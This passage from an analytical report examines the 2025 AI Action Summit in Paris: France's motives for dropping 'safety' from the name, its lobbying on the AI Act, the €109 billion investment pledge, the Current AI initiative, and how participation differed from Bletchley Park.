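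The report therefore already contains nearly all the reasons she gave in July: impatience with talk, doubts about alarming scenarios, help for countries without an AI industry, and a preference for standards. But she put less emphasis on binding measures than the report had, speaking of standards and published results without mentioning a world organisation.

### Resisting the American and British approach

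Outside observers attributed other motives to France. Pouget, writing five days after Bouverot recorded her interview, thought the French vision of openness and innovation was "at least in part designed to oppose" the way Britain and the United States treated AI as a security problem. He said France signed the international declarations about grave threats from AI while playing those threats down.

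Pouget's best evidence is the commission's reaction to a 2023 order by Biden. The order required American providers of computing power to tell their government when foreigners used it to train powerful models. The commission saw this as an attempt to slow AI development abroad, make economic espionage easier and strengthen American domination. Pouget remarks that its members were apparently unimpressed by the reporting duties that Biden had also placed on American AI companies. People who held this view saw "safety" partly as a name for American control over access to AI.

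This motive fits what Bouverot said about the word's focus on risk, though in the interview she never criticised American or British policy and said that France wanted to work with the US government. But in its joint declaration with China in May 2024, France was still willing to speak of promoting AI's safety along with its development, and the two presidents welcomed the Bletchley Declaration. French diplomats seem to have objected to letting "safety" define the whole subject, though they had no general objection to the word.

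Pouget connects this resistance to Macron's long-standing wish for a European "third way" between the United States and China. Macron had promoted openness in AI since at least 2018. In May 2024 he called the dominance of American and Chinese technology companies "insane" and wanted the French start-ups Mistral AI and H to provide European competition, according to The Next Web's *Macron* (2024). Clara Chappaz, who later became France's minister for AI, similarly complained that AI's value is "very concentrated in the hands of a few players", according to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*.

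France hardly hid this motive. The French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* called for AI that serves everyone and will "preserve our sovereignty". A summit about sharing computing power and data could attract countries that felt shut out by the American giants, so the third way and the stated aim of inclusion support each other. The two aims diverge where French interests differ from those of poorer countries. Nigeria, for example, does not obviously gain from depending on a Parisian company rather than a Californian one. Pouget warned that France would have to convince others that it was not simply protecting its own would-be champions.

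### Mistral and the AI Act

That suspicion came mainly from France's behaviour over the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. During negotiations, France joined Germany and Italy in trying to loosen the rules for the most powerful models. According to Neuillé, opponents of those rules argued that they could be fatal to Mistral and other promising European companies. Mistral also lobbied for softer rules. France, which Pouget writes "almost sank" the Act, held out until the last minute and voted for it only after pressing for amendments.

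Macron's attitude to regulation predated this dispute. In June 2023, months before Bletchley, he called for rules that would not hold back technology companies' growth (Corbet, 2023, *France's Macron wants to boost AI*). He also said that Europe was too far behind in innovation and was regulating too slowly.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, said in early 2025 that people concerned about safety believed the French had downgraded it. To him, this looked like a way of announcing that France wanted to "charge ahead" and would put no obligations on companies that did business there.

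France's lobbying over the AI Act is strong evidence that it wanted lighter rules for companies like Mistral, but weaker evidence that this was why it chose the name. The argument over the Act's text was largely over by May 2024, and a summit's title could not change a European law. Mistral had also joined the testing session at Bletchley and signed the safety commitments in Seoul, so it could evidently accept voluntary promises under the word "safety". A new name might still have helped Mistral indirectly, by making it seem less normal for governments to demand more.

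The lobbying is hard to reconcile, though, with Bouverot's wish to get beyond voluntary commitments. The most obvious way to do that is to pass a law, and her government had spent months weakening one. Her position is consistent only if technical standards and public test results can achieve much of what legal duties would. They may help, because customers and investors can use them to compare companies, but a published result does not by itself oblige a developer to hold back a dangerous model. In the interview, she mildly defended the AI Act, arguing that one set of European rules spares companies from following different ones in Germany, France and Spain.

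### Attracting investment

Other critics thought the organisers were mostly promoting France. Andrea Miotti, who directs Control AI, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme AI risks, said the summit looked like "a French industry fair" and accused the organisers of diverting a meeting about safety from its subject. *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre*, published by the French technology newsletter cafetech during the summit, contrasted the official aim of AI in the general interest with what it called a vast operation to promote France. It cited an investment plan that Macron had announced on television just before the leaders met.

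Bouverot had also been fairly open about the business side. She told Haddad about Choose France, an annual event at Versailles where the government courts foreign companies, and said other European countries were asking whether France would organise something similar for them around the summit. She was inviting chief executives and venture capitalists everywhere she went, and wanted one day for start-ups, large companies, researchers, civil society and artists. Neuillé adds that France needed American money and chips for companies such as Mistral to keep up, which gave it a reason to stay attractive to investors even as it promised more independence.

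The wish to attract investors fits Bouverot's remark about the front foot, because a host that wants investment has a clear reason to avoid a word it associates with holding back. It fits less well with her promise that the summit would not be for the happy few, because investors go where there is already talent, electricity and money. Sunak had also courted investors under the name of safety, so doing so did not require a new name.

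## What "action" produced: the Paris agenda and its results

The summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 was Bouverot's chance to show that governments were "not just meeting to meet". The organisers titled one chapter of the French government's press kit "An Action Summit", but they used "action" in three senses, and a result that counts as action in one sense may not count in another.

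In its plainest sense, "action" meant deliverables. Bouverot promised "a week of tangible action". The organisers would present 50 projects that use AI for social and environmental goals and launch a large initiative to give more countries access to the technology. "Action" also meant economic opportunity. The organisers wanted companies to develop AI and roll it out quickly, and they asked governments to present policies that would help. Finally, the word covered a broader agenda than Bletchley's or Seoul's. The organisers wrote that "no subject will be avoided", and the agenda had room for jobs, copyright, energy use and the concentration of AI in a few companies.

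### Five work tracks

The organisers divided the work into five tracks: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and the global governance of AI. Each track had its own envoy and a group of governments, companies and campaigners that had been meeting since the summer of 2024.

They intended this breadth to draw in countries that had not taken part in earlier talks. French officials counted seven countries, including France, that took part in every major international AI initiative, and 119 that took part in none. A government whose companies build no frontier models can add little to a discussion of how to test them, but AI will still affect its hospitals, schools, workers and languages. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists three objectives for the whole programme: access for many people to independent, safe and reliable AI, less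 environmental damage, and effective and inclusive global governance.

The governments agreed on few specific measures towards these objectives. In the final declaration, CSIS found a platform for public-interest AI, a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs, and a promise to do more about the environment. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits because of the lack of tangible results. Companies, foundations and individual governments made the largest promises in Paris, separately from the declaration.

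### Macron's closing speech

Macron closed the first day with a speech to entrepreneurs, investors and politicians. He began, in French, by talking about the venue, the Grand Palais, which was finished in 1900, when France and Europe were embracing industrial progress. He said they needed the same belief in progress now. Then he welcomed €109 billion of private investment in French AI.

Macron switched to English to make the case for investing in France. He said it had engineers, 35 sites ready for data centres and plenty of low-carbon electricity, most of it nuclear. He contrasted Donald Trump's slogan, "drill, baby, drill", with France's "plug, baby, plug". He urged his audience to "choose Europe and France for AI" and added that "this is exactly what this summit is about".

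He also wanted everything to go faster. He said "Let's rush" and used some form of the word "accelerate" more than a dozen times. His model was the restoration of Notre-Dame, which he described as a matter of setting a deadline, putting somebody in charge and streamlining procedures. He promised the same approach to data centres and permits.

Macron said that AI should serve humanity, and he promised to keep protecting copyright and children. But he left regulation and the public interest to the next day's meeting of leaders, and mentioned AI's demand for electricity only as an opportunity for France. In her introduction to the press kit, Bouverot had written that the public interest should be central to AI development. She wanted the summit to consider the digital and environmental transitions together, and she did not mention investment.

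Some of this difference comes from the occasion. Macron was talking to investors, and in his editorial for the press kit he gave more space to shared benefits and inclusive governance. Bouverot had also been inviting venture capitalists to Paris for months. Still, the president told a full hall what the summit was about, and by then "action" mostly meant building quickly in France.

### The €109 billion

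The investment was by far the summit's largest result, at least on paper. Macron announced the figure on Sunday 9 February, the day before the summit opened. The magazine Managers reported that private companies would provide the money over the coming years, and that Macron compared the plan to Stargate, an American programme to spend at least $500 billion on AI infrastructure. In his speech he called the two sums equivalent after adjusting for the size of each market.

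If anything, that was modest. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025), a French think tank, puts France's economy at about a tenth the size of America's, so €109 billion is roughly twice as large as Stargate in proportion. But Stargate is one American programme, while the French figure adds up the plans of many companies. The think tank wanted France to have at least 5 to 6 gigawatts of power for AI computing by 2028. It calculated that a more ambitious target of 20 gigawatts by 2030 would cost €250–300 billion, more than double what Macron had announced.

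Some of the investment was planned before the summit. The United Arab Emirates had announced its part on 6 February, and Macron said at the summit that the companies were "confirming" theirs, which suggests that at least a few had already decided. Macron also could not guarantee the money, which belonged to the investors. He could make building easier, but he set no deadlines and no penalty for a company that changed its plans.

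*Follow the money* (Lahaye, 2026), an investigation for the Observatoire des multinationales, a French group critical of the data-centre boom, gives the best account of what happened next. It cites figures from the newspaper La Tribune, according to which the government had secured nearly €90 billion of the total ten months after the summit, and companies were planning 48 more data centres in France. *Souveraineté numérique* (2026), a student report from the École de guerre économique, cites a United Nations count of $69 billion in investment announced over nine months. Both sums are planned investment, not completed construction.

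The largest project that Lahaye describes was still a plan in May 2026. The Emirati fund MGX, Mistral, the chip designer Nvidia and the French public bank Bpifrance want to build a data centre at Fouju, south-east of Paris, that would eventually draw 1.4 gigawatts. MGX alone plans to invest €30–50 billion. If the €109 billion includes that money, as seems likely, between a quarter and a half of the total depends on one investor at one site. The American company CloudHQ opened France's largest data centre, a 120-megawatt site at Lisses, in 2025, but construction had almost certainly started before the summit.

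The French state did keep its commitments. Officials extended the list of ready sites from 35 to 63, and in April 2026 parliament passed a law that lets the government treat data centres as projects of major national interest. According to Lahaye, developers can use this status to bypass environmental and planning rules. Other incentives predate the summit. Operators have paid less electricity tax since 2018, and some have had faster grid connections since 2024.

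It is doubtful that all this gives France more independence. Ophélie Coelho, a researcher at the French institute IRIS, told Lahaye that "digital sovereignty" had become a marketing slogan. A data centre in France brings building work and tax revenue, but its owner may be in California or Abu Dhabi. The head of one French operator estimated that French firms account for less than 10 per cent of the sector. Nvidia designs nearly 90 per cent of the graphics processors in data centres, and American law can give the US authorities access to data that American companies store in France.

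It is also unclear how much of the money depended on the summit. CSIS thought the event's size helped France attract investors, and a set date for heads of state and chief executives to meet gave companies a reason to settle their plans. But companies were also investing elsewhere. An article on the finance site BeBeez pointed out that Britain had announced billions for data centres a month earlier, and that Microsoft and Amazon had promised billions to Germany in 2024.

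France soon attracted a comparable sum without an AI summit. At the Choose France gathering in June 2026, the Japanese company SoftBank promised €45 billion for three data centres in the north of the country by 2031, according to GDN Online's *France attracts $108bn foreign investment*. That is about two-fifths of the €109 billion announced in Paris. *Choose France 2026* (Nachez, 2026) reports that investors announced €93 billion that day, but only SoftBank's €45 billion was contractually firm. The rest consisted of conditional sums and plans spread over several years. The €109 billion announced in Paris may also include commitments that were not firm.

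### Current AI

The large initiative that Bouverot had promised was Current AI, a non-profit that funds AI tools and data anyone can use. Its founder, Martin Tisné, had been the summit's envoy for public-interest AI. Current AI's launch announcement, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), gives its starting budget as $400 million. The core partners were the French government, Google, Salesforce, the philanthropic group AI Collaborative and the Ford, MacArthur and McGovern foundations. Eight other governments, including those of Nigeria, Kenya, Chile and Germany, supported it.

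The partners planned to widen access to data in fields such as health and education, to pay for open software, and to develop ways of auditing AI systems. They did not say in the announcement how much each would contribute. *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that France put in €100 million, about a quarter of the total.

They also set a much higher target, which the MacArthur Foundation gives as $2.5 billion over five years. That is $500 million a year, close to the €500 million a year that the French AI Commission had proposed for a public-interest fund in March 2024. The organisation was new, but the idea was almost a year old, and Bouverot had helped write the proposal.

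Current AI started slowly. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, who had led AI strategy at Mozilla, arrived in January 2026, eleven months after the launch. In July 2026 Stanciuc reported that it had only just started spending. Total commitments were slightly above the original $400 million, so after 17 months the partners had secured about a sixth of their five-year funding goal.

A new funder needs time to hire people and choose projects, so a slow start doesn't prove that the rest of the money will never arrive. Bdeir also told MIT Solve, a programme that supports social entrepreneurs, that Current AI is complicated to run because it is "a tech company, and a philanthropy, and a government organization at once" (Graham, *Open Source Is Mischief*).

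Current AI's projects are closer to Bouverot's examples than to Macron's speech. With Bhashini, an Indian language-technology programme, it built a prototype device that answers spoken questions offline in more than 22 languages, according to Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI*. It also gives grants for AI that preserves local cultures. Bdeir traced her interest in the subject to asking an image generator for a picture of an Iftar, the meal that ends a day of fasting for Muslims. The picture showed orange hummus, tiny portions and no water.

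Both projects address real gaps, because a company has little commercial reason to serve speakers of a small language who can't pay much. It is harder to see how Current AI could become the public alternative to the big companies' systems that Bdeir wants. Lahaye cites an estimate that five American companies put nearly $1 trillion into large data centres in 2025. One of them is the parent company of Google, which also funds Current AI. Bdeir insists that the funders expect no return. Even so, the organisers had complained in the press kit that a few private companies controlled too much of AI, and Google is one of those companies.

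Current AI owed more to the summit than any other result the organisers announced. More than 200 people had worked on it in the public-interest track, and the summit gave the funders a deadline to agree. The supporting governments promised to back it and to promote AI in the public interest, but the announcement contains no timetable for payment and no consequence for a partner that fails to pay. Bouverot had complained that voluntary commitments by AI companies were no longer enough, but Current AI, her own main deliverable, also relied on partners paying voluntarily.

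Macron welcomed Current AI too, partly because, as he said in the launch announcement, it would help to develop "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe" and make the market more diverse. Bdeir has found the same argument useful, telling MIT Solve that openness currently appeals to governments mainly because they worry about depending on American companies and on political decisions in Washington.

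### The coalition for sustainable AI

France also used the summit to launch a coalition for sustainable AI with the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union. Governments, companies and international organisations joined it voluntarily. In the press kit, the organisers had cited a forecast that the AI sector would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023, and called this unsustainable.

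They wanted governments and companies to commit to low-carbon energy, research AI's environmental impact, consider that impact when evaluating models, and agree on new standards. Bouverot presented the subject as a first for international diplomacy. It was new as a main theme of the summit series, but the organisers acknowledged that the International Energy Agency, the OECD and UNESCO had already done much of the groundwork. The summit mostly brought this work to leaders' attention, and CSIS found no substantial environmental commitments in the declaration.

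The other difficulty is that France was asking the world to use less energy for AI while inviting companies to build some of Europe's largest data centres. The organisers responded by pointing to nuclear power. A data centre in France causes lower emissions than one that runs on coal or gas, and the country had electricity to spare, with record net exports of 89 terawatt-hours in 2024.

That surplus is large but limited. SoftBank's three sites are to have a combined 3.1 gigawatts. If they and the Fouju centre ran constantly at full power, they would use about 39 terawatt-hours a year, more than two-fifths of the 2024 exports. Local grids may come under strain before the surplus runs out. Pauline Denis, an engineer at the Shift Project, a French think tank on energy and climate, expects conflict over electricity because data centres cluster around Paris and Marseille. Running AI on low-carbon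 power does not make it more frugal, which was the stated aim. The law of April 2026 also weakened environmental checks on data centres.

### A French trade fair?

The organisers' own documents lend some support to Andrea Miotti of Control AI's charge that Paris was "a French industry fair". In the press kit, four pages on France as "a global leader in artificial intelligence" come before the chapter on the summit. They cover research tax credits, a visa for technology workers and electricity contracts that fix prices for five to fifteen years. These details would be useful to an investor but have little to do with international cooperation. CSIS also thought Macron had clearly used the summit to present France as Europe's leader in AI.

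The organisers openly wanted a showcase. They believed businesses and public bodies would adopt AI more readily once they had seen it working, and they hoped successful examples would reassure hesitant companies. They also looked well beyond France for exhibits. The Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit, ran an international call for the 50 public-interest projects, and India co-chaired the event. Much of the promotion took place at a separate Business Day at the start-up campus Station F.

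This is a reasonable defence of the exhibits. It works less well for Macron's speech. He spoke on the summit's main stage, not at Station F, and asked people to choose France rather than to choose AI. European leaders followed his example the next day. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced €200 billion for AI in Europe. More than 60 companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of it.

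Sunak had also promoted the UK to investors at Bletchley, but mostly outside the meeting. In Paris, the investment pitch was part of the programme. CSIS observed that while industry and investors looked for business, the other participants seemed to be holding "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit", much of it at around 100 side events.

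## Who took part in Paris, compared with Bletchley Park

CSIS puts attendance in Paris at more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, about ten times the number Britain had planned for at Bletchley. An increase that large changes the mix of guests whatever the host calls the meeting. The summits also differed in their agendas and invitations, and France chose India as co-chair, so the word "action" is only one possible reason different people came.

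The day before Bletchley opened, the UK government published a list of the 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 companies and industry groups, 27 foreign governments and seven multilateral organisations taking part. For Paris, French officials gave totals, categories and examples instead. The Paris column below draws mainly on the French government's press kit and on *L'IA & le monde du travail* (2025), the programme of a jobs conference that the French Labour Ministry (Ministère du Travail) held during the summit.

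| Group | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Planned for about 100 people; 120 organisations listed besides the British government | More than 1,000 people |
| Countries | Britain and 27 others, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria | Over 100, with India as co-chair |
| Host ministries | Science, innovation and technology | Foreign affairs as coordinator; labour, culture and ecology with their own events |
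| Companies | 40, including trade bodies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Tencent, Mistral AI | No separate total: developers, start-ups, investors, and users of AI such as Schneider Electric and Adecco |
| Research and civil society | 46: the Alan Turing Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now, the Center for AI Safety | No separate total: Mozilla, Creative Commons, Access Now, European Digital Rights |
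| Trade unions | None listed | Seven at the labour conference: five French confederations, one European and one international |
| Creators' organisations | None listed | Artists at a cultural weekend; the press kit names no organisation |

### Ministries

Donelan's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was responsible for the Bletchley summit and dealt mostly with similar ministries in other countries. South Korea's science ministry attended, and France's statements on the summit came from its digital and finance ministers.

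For the Paris summit, Bouverot worked for Macron and the Foreign Ministry coordinated the other ministries' contributions, so no technology ministry was in charge. This suited public-interest AI, since offering help to poorer countries is work for diplomats. Barrot, who had been digital minister at the time of Bletchley, was now foreign minister. On the eve of the summit he was due to host the Global Partnership on AI, one of the bodies Britain had left to deal with subjects it did not want to discuss.

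The track on work brought in the biggest group of newcomers. On 10 February the French Labour Ministry held an all-day conference in its own building with its minister, Astrid Panosyan-Bouvet, and Gilbert Houngbo, head of the International Labour Organization. The programme also lists Brazil's labour minister and the European Commission's vice-president for jobs and social rights, both by video. Ana Dujic, a director general at the German labour ministry, presented the ministry's observatory on AI at work. The British department behind the Bletchley summit also sent its policy lead on AI and the labour market to talk about an international survey of workers.

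The speakers covered productivity, health and safety, recruitment software and algorithmic management, in which software assigns or supervises people's work. Britain had left discussion of job automation to other forums, so it had little reason to invite a labour minister to Bletchley.

The Culture Ministry took part through a weekend of public events on 8 and 9 February, where artists showed work made with AI and debated copyright, heritage and the future of museums. On 11 February the Ministry for the Ecological Transition hosted an event on AI's environmental impact. Both ministries had clear roles, but outside the main summit. The labour conference also took place away from the Grand Palais, on the day Macron addressed investors there.

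### Companies

Most of the leading AI developers of 2023 were at Bletchley, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Alibaba. Half of the 40 industry participants had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The British also invited smaller firms, such as the French-founded Hugging Face, and chip designers, such as Nvidia and Arm. Almost every company on the list builds AI, supplies the tools for it or tests it, rather than only using it in some other business.

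The Paris organisers invited "all actors in the value chain" and wanted them to show each other what they were doing. The labour conference opened with speakers from the electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric and from a French dairy company. Later that day, the recruitment firm Adecco explained how it uses AI to hire people. Such companies have no frontier models to test, but they decide whether AI changes people's jobs. Developers also came, and CSIS reports that those that had signed the Seoul commitments used the stage mainly to present new products.

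Bletchley had no equivalent of the Business Day that France held on 11 February at Station F. The organisers planned it for companies of all sizes, investors and financial institutions to discuss working AI systems and the market for funding them. According to the French government's *France 2030 & IA* (2025), the state investment plan France 2030 contributed demonstration stands, panels and pitches by the teams behind 35 projects called "Convergence IA" challenges. The state had launched these projects in late November, so the teams were presenting about two months' work.

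The leaders met separately at the Grand Palais on the same day, so the Business Day gave most start-ups access to investors and customers rather than to heads of government. But Macron invited some leading figures in AI to dinner with his counterparts at the Élysée Palace, and European chief executives joined a meeting there with heads of state and three members of the European Commission, according to Agence Europe's *Paris welcomes Heads of State and European Commissioners for AI Summit* (2025).

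### Unions, artists and campaigners

The British list of participants at Bletchley includes critics such as the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Mozilla, all of which work on harms that AI already causes. Some of the civil society participants issued a joint statement there that raised concerns about algorithms that affect workers' pay and automated decisions about social benefits (AI Now Institute, *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*). The list included no trade unions, although the main British and American union federations had complained about this before the summit.

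People the government had left out of the Bletchley summit could go to the AI Fringe, a set of events held alongside it to bring in communities "historically underrepresented" in discussions of AI safety.

Unions were much better represented in Paris than at Bletchley Park. All five of France's main confederations, from the moderate CFDT to the more militant CGT, sent speakers to the labour conference, as did their European and international federations. Employers' groups also took part, and the two sides had 80 minutes on the programme to exchange views. Bouverot had begun meeting union representatives by July 2024, when she told the Washington AI Network that "you cannot do this transformation against the unions".

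There is less evidence that creators' organisations gained as much. The organisers promised artists a role in the summit and listed copyright and payment for creative work among its main concerns, but their press kit names no authors' society, musicians' union or publishers' association. Individual artists could exhibit their work and join debates during the cultural weekend, but that is different from having an organisation negotiate for them. The participant closest to such an organisation was Creative Commons, a non-profit that writes free licences for creative work, which spoke on a panel about international AI governance.

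Development was a more prominent topic than at Bletchley, partly because India was co-chair. *The Forum's Guide to the AI Action Summit* (2025) describes a closed session on AI in Africa, run by the Paris Peace Forum, that covered infrastructure and governance. TEDIC, a digital rights group from Paraguay, noted in *AI Action Summit* that the African Union was highly visible while Latin America was largely absent. Chile, Brazil and Costa Rica attended but had little effect on the agenda.

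Digital rights groups attended, though many of them thought there were too few places. Five days before the summit, campaigners and academics complained in *Global AI governance* (2025), an appeal from the French digital policy think tank Renaissance Numérique, that nobody yet knew which civil society organisations could attend or on what terms. The signatories included Wikimedia France, AlgorithmWatch, Data Privacy Brasil and a co-founder of PauseIA, a French group that wants to pause AI development. They asked for open selection, a requirement that officials respond to civil society's submissions, and funding for groups that cannot afford to take part. The late decisions were also a barrier, because a small organisation from Lagos or São Paulo would struggle to plan a trip to Paris at five days' notice.

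Damini Satija of Amnesty International (2025) called civil society's part in the main agenda "wholly inadequate" before the summit began. Access Now, a digital rights organisation that attended, wrote afterwards in *AI Action Summit* that the organisers had invited few civil society groups, especially from outside the rich countries, and had given priority to speakers from technology companies. Konstantinos Komaitis wrote in DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts but limited opportunities* (2025) that tickets were extremely difficult for civil society to get.

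Other participants were happier. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, which had also been at Bletchley, thought the French had done "a good job of broadening the tent", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*. In *The AI Action Summit & Civil Society's (Possible) Impact* (2025), Creative Commons welcomed the diverse voices on panels and in workshops, and reported that many other groups had noticed a marked change of tone since the summits in Britain and South Korea.

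These accounts are compatible, because Paris almost certainly had more campaigners than Bletchley but they may have made up a smaller share of a much bigger guest list. Academic and civil society bodies made up 38 per cent of the organisations on the British list, although many of these were universities. Nobody can calculate the French figure without a similar list for Paris, which is a good reason for future hosts to publish their lists.

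### Where the safety groups went

At Bletchley, organisations concerned with extreme risks took part in the main meeting. They included the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and the Alignment Research Center, as well as Apollo Research, which the British government counted as industry.

According to CSIS, discussion of the risks of frontier models and loss of human control took place mostly at side events in Paris. Bengio seemed to attend all of them. Safety researchers relied on these events much as campaigners on everyday harms had relied on fringe events in 2023.

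Campaigners and researchers had some part in the official process. Safety was no longer in the summit's name, but the trust track covered it along with security. That track involved more than 20 governments, some 50 civil society organisations and around 30 companies.

The heads of government were meeting elsewhere, but Griffin said the side events allowed "freer conversations", in which people could express anger about how few companies control AI. She had not heard that criticism made so sharply at any other large gathering on AI.

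### What the consultation found

The organisers wanted to show that many people had shaped the summit before it began. They counted more than 700 participants in the five working groups, which they called contact groups, though the French Foreign Ministry's web page on the summit gives the number as more than 800. The public-interest AI group had over 200 people, the global governance group had 70 partners, and the future of work group had almost 40 representatives. The organisers also said they had consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations. More than 500 organisations came to five meetings held for civil society.

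They also supported a public consultation, which the online platform Make.org ran with Sciences Po, the French Digital Council and other partners in the autumn of 2024. *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024) reports the results. Over seven weeks, 11,661 people submitted 575 proposals and cast 121,325 votes for, against or neutral. Analysts grouped similar proposals and classed ideas as popular if more than 60 per cent of votes were in favour, or controversial if they had less support and a sizeable vote against.

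The popular idea with the most proposals, 34, was to monitor AI's expansion and keep it under human control. These participants worried about abuses and a "potential loss of control", the danger that Bouverot called unproven a few months later. Another 27 proposals would have limited AI to certain uses, such as by restricting it in recruitment and weapons while accepting it in medical research. Voters also liked stronger regulation, protection for artists' work, and scientific reports on AI similar to those on climate change.

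Participants were much less sure about some of the organisers' favourite ideas. The proposals to "address public interest issues through AI" and to make AI accessible to as many people as possible were controversial, the second because participants disagreed about spending money on it. Both proposals are close to the aims of Current AI, the summit's main initiative. Participants did support AI for diagnosing illness, so they seem to have wanted specific uses they could judge rather than a general promise that AI would do good. A total ban on AI was also controversial.

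Participants were self-selected, and the number of proposals measures how many people had an idea, not how strongly others supported it. The report compares participants' age and gender with those of the French population, which suggests that most of them lived in France. Even so, people answering a question about how AI could serve the public good wrote strikingly often about controlling it.

Experts reached similar conclusions. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, consulted more than 200 people from universities, unions, non-profits and scientific organisations on five continents. Its *Citizens and Experts Unite* reports support for clear thresholds for oversight and for a "report card" on whether AI companies keep their commitments. Participants also preferred to use AI where its value was clear and its risks manageable rather than deploy it widely, which was far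 from Macron's "Let's rush".

The consultation probably came too late to change the summit's main plans. According to Make.org's project page, *AI and Democracy* (2024), the organisers would receive a summary in December 2024. But Bouverot had named public-interest AI as the main deliverable in July, two months before voting opened. By 26 November, France had sent other EU governments a note, held in the records of the Council of the European Union, listing three possible main results: a platform for inclusive AI, measures on sustainability and clearer global governance. The public could still have influenced the details, but the organisers did not explain which proposals they had adopted or rejected. Renaissance Numérique's proposed duty to respond would have addressed this problem.

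### Being in the room

At Bletchley's roundtables, academics and campaigners talked directly to ministers and company executives. There were few places, but a campaigner who got one had a good chance of being heard.

France planned for hundreds of people from different sectors to "mingle and interact" on the first day and for leading civil society figures to join heads of state in the plenary on the second. Komaitis describes a more divided summit, in which governments did not engage directly with other participants on the first day, met behind closed doors on the second and wrote the final text on their own. Creative Commons was pleased with its panel but acknowledged that civil society did not "hold the pen". A guest in Paris may well have had less contact with governments than a guest at Bletchley, because Paris had so many more guests.

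People outside government also had some influence on the declaration, mainly through months of preparation and mostly on projects that no government opposed. Before the summit, the group on the future of work, which included unions and employers, was already developing the declaration's network of job observatories. Current AI also grew out of a contact group.

Participants said less about the questions that divide companies from their critics. Digital Journal (2025) reported that they generally avoided the disruption of jobs, despite the conference at the Labour Ministry. Other groups also objected to the summit's priorities. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign organisations, attended but said in a post that it regretted that the summit had put business needs above the public interest.

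In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) call this a "participation paradox", in which hosts increasingly ask civil society to speak but seldom let it set the agenda or make decisions. They found that the working groups in Paris varied in influence and that access to the main summit was restricted. They have since seen the same pattern in New Delhi.

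Later in February 2025, The Future Society and Renaissance Numérique asked civil society organisations to rank ten measures that governments could take next, drawn from an official side event in Paris. *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025) reports the 44 responses. Legally binding "red lines" against certain dangerous or uncontrollable AI systems ranked first, with an average score of 7.25 out of 10, followed by independent audits at 6.52. Large projects to use AI for good scored 3.77, and regular high-level AI summits came last at 3.16.

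The sample of 44 organisations is small, and the organisers, who distributed the survey through civil society networks and professional channels, did not claim that it represented the whole sector. But the replies suggest that wider participation did not by itself reduce the demand for safety measures. If these organisations had written the Paris agenda, it would have looked more like a stricter version of Bletchley's that also covered present harms.

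### Did the word "action" change who came?

None of the participants quoted here gave the summit's new name as a reason for attending or staying away. Creative Commons, which comes closest to explaining its decision, cited the topics, saying that its work on public-interest AI and open data made Paris an important venue. The loudest critics wanted more places, so the word "action" had evidently not put them off, and enough safety researchers came to fill side events.

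The size of the two summits explains much of the difference in who took part. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped to plan Bletchley, said the guest list would be short because the site was small and the hosts wanted a focused summit, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). The site was a real constraint. Workers put up more than ten temporary structures there and turned a football stadium in Milton Keynes into the accreditation centre, as FCDO Services' *Scaling the summit* recounts. France had the Grand Palais, an Olympic venue the summer before. Komaitis compared hosting an AI summit to hosting the Olympics, where countries pay heavily for prestige. A French summit on safety with the same ambitions could have been just as large.

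Clifford's wish for focus is a better argument that the label influenced who was invited, because a summit on the safety of frontier models needs fewer kinds of guest. But the focus came from Britain's agenda rather than from the label. The British definition of AI safety included economic and psychological harm, so Britain could have justified inviting unions, consumer groups and artists under the same title, as the unions had asked.

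The change of name isn't needed to explain India's larger role in Paris either. India had been an ordinary guest at Bletchley. For Paris it joined the steering committee and all five working groups, and co-chaired the one on global governance. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital told Computer Weekly that "this was a France-India summit" and credited Macron with inviting a country that already runs digital public services on a huge scale. Inviting India was a diplomatic decision, and governments outside the rich world had already been willing to attend a safety summit, since Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all went to Bletchley.

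The Élysée also made a separate decision to invite a wide range of countries. Macron's office said it did not want "just a conversation between the US and China" and hoped to hear from every country that AI affects (Maddyness, *Everything you need to know about the AI Action Summit*, 2025). French envoys travelled widely to recruit participants, and the five tracks gave labour ministers, museums and manufacturers a reason to accept.

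The leaders' guest list hardly changed in Seoul, when "safety" was dropped from the summit's name. The guests changed in Paris, when the host also changed the agenda, the venue and the invitations. Dropping "safety" was evidently not enough to bring in new people, but this is a rough comparison, and it leaves open what effect adding "action" might have had.

The "action" label shows most clearly in the French rules for invitations. According to the press kit, the organisers chose private-sector and civil society guests "in recognition of their commitment to the action promoted by the Summit". Officials could have used that test to favour people with projects to launch over people who wanted AI development to slow down. There is no evidence that they turned anyone away on those grounds, but they did not publish how they chose guests, so this is hard to rule out.

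The new framing may also have affected what guests felt able to say. Griffin thought the first two summits had treated open-source AI only as a risk, and that Paris changed the conversation about it. Mozilla had also been at Bletchley, so the difference she saw was in how its ideas were received.

The guests most likely to have come because of the word "action" are investors and ordinary businesses, since Bouverot believed that talk of safety made people hesitant. The new word can't have had much effect on the biggest technology companies, which had already come to the "safety" summit at Bletchley.

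## What happened to safety in Paris

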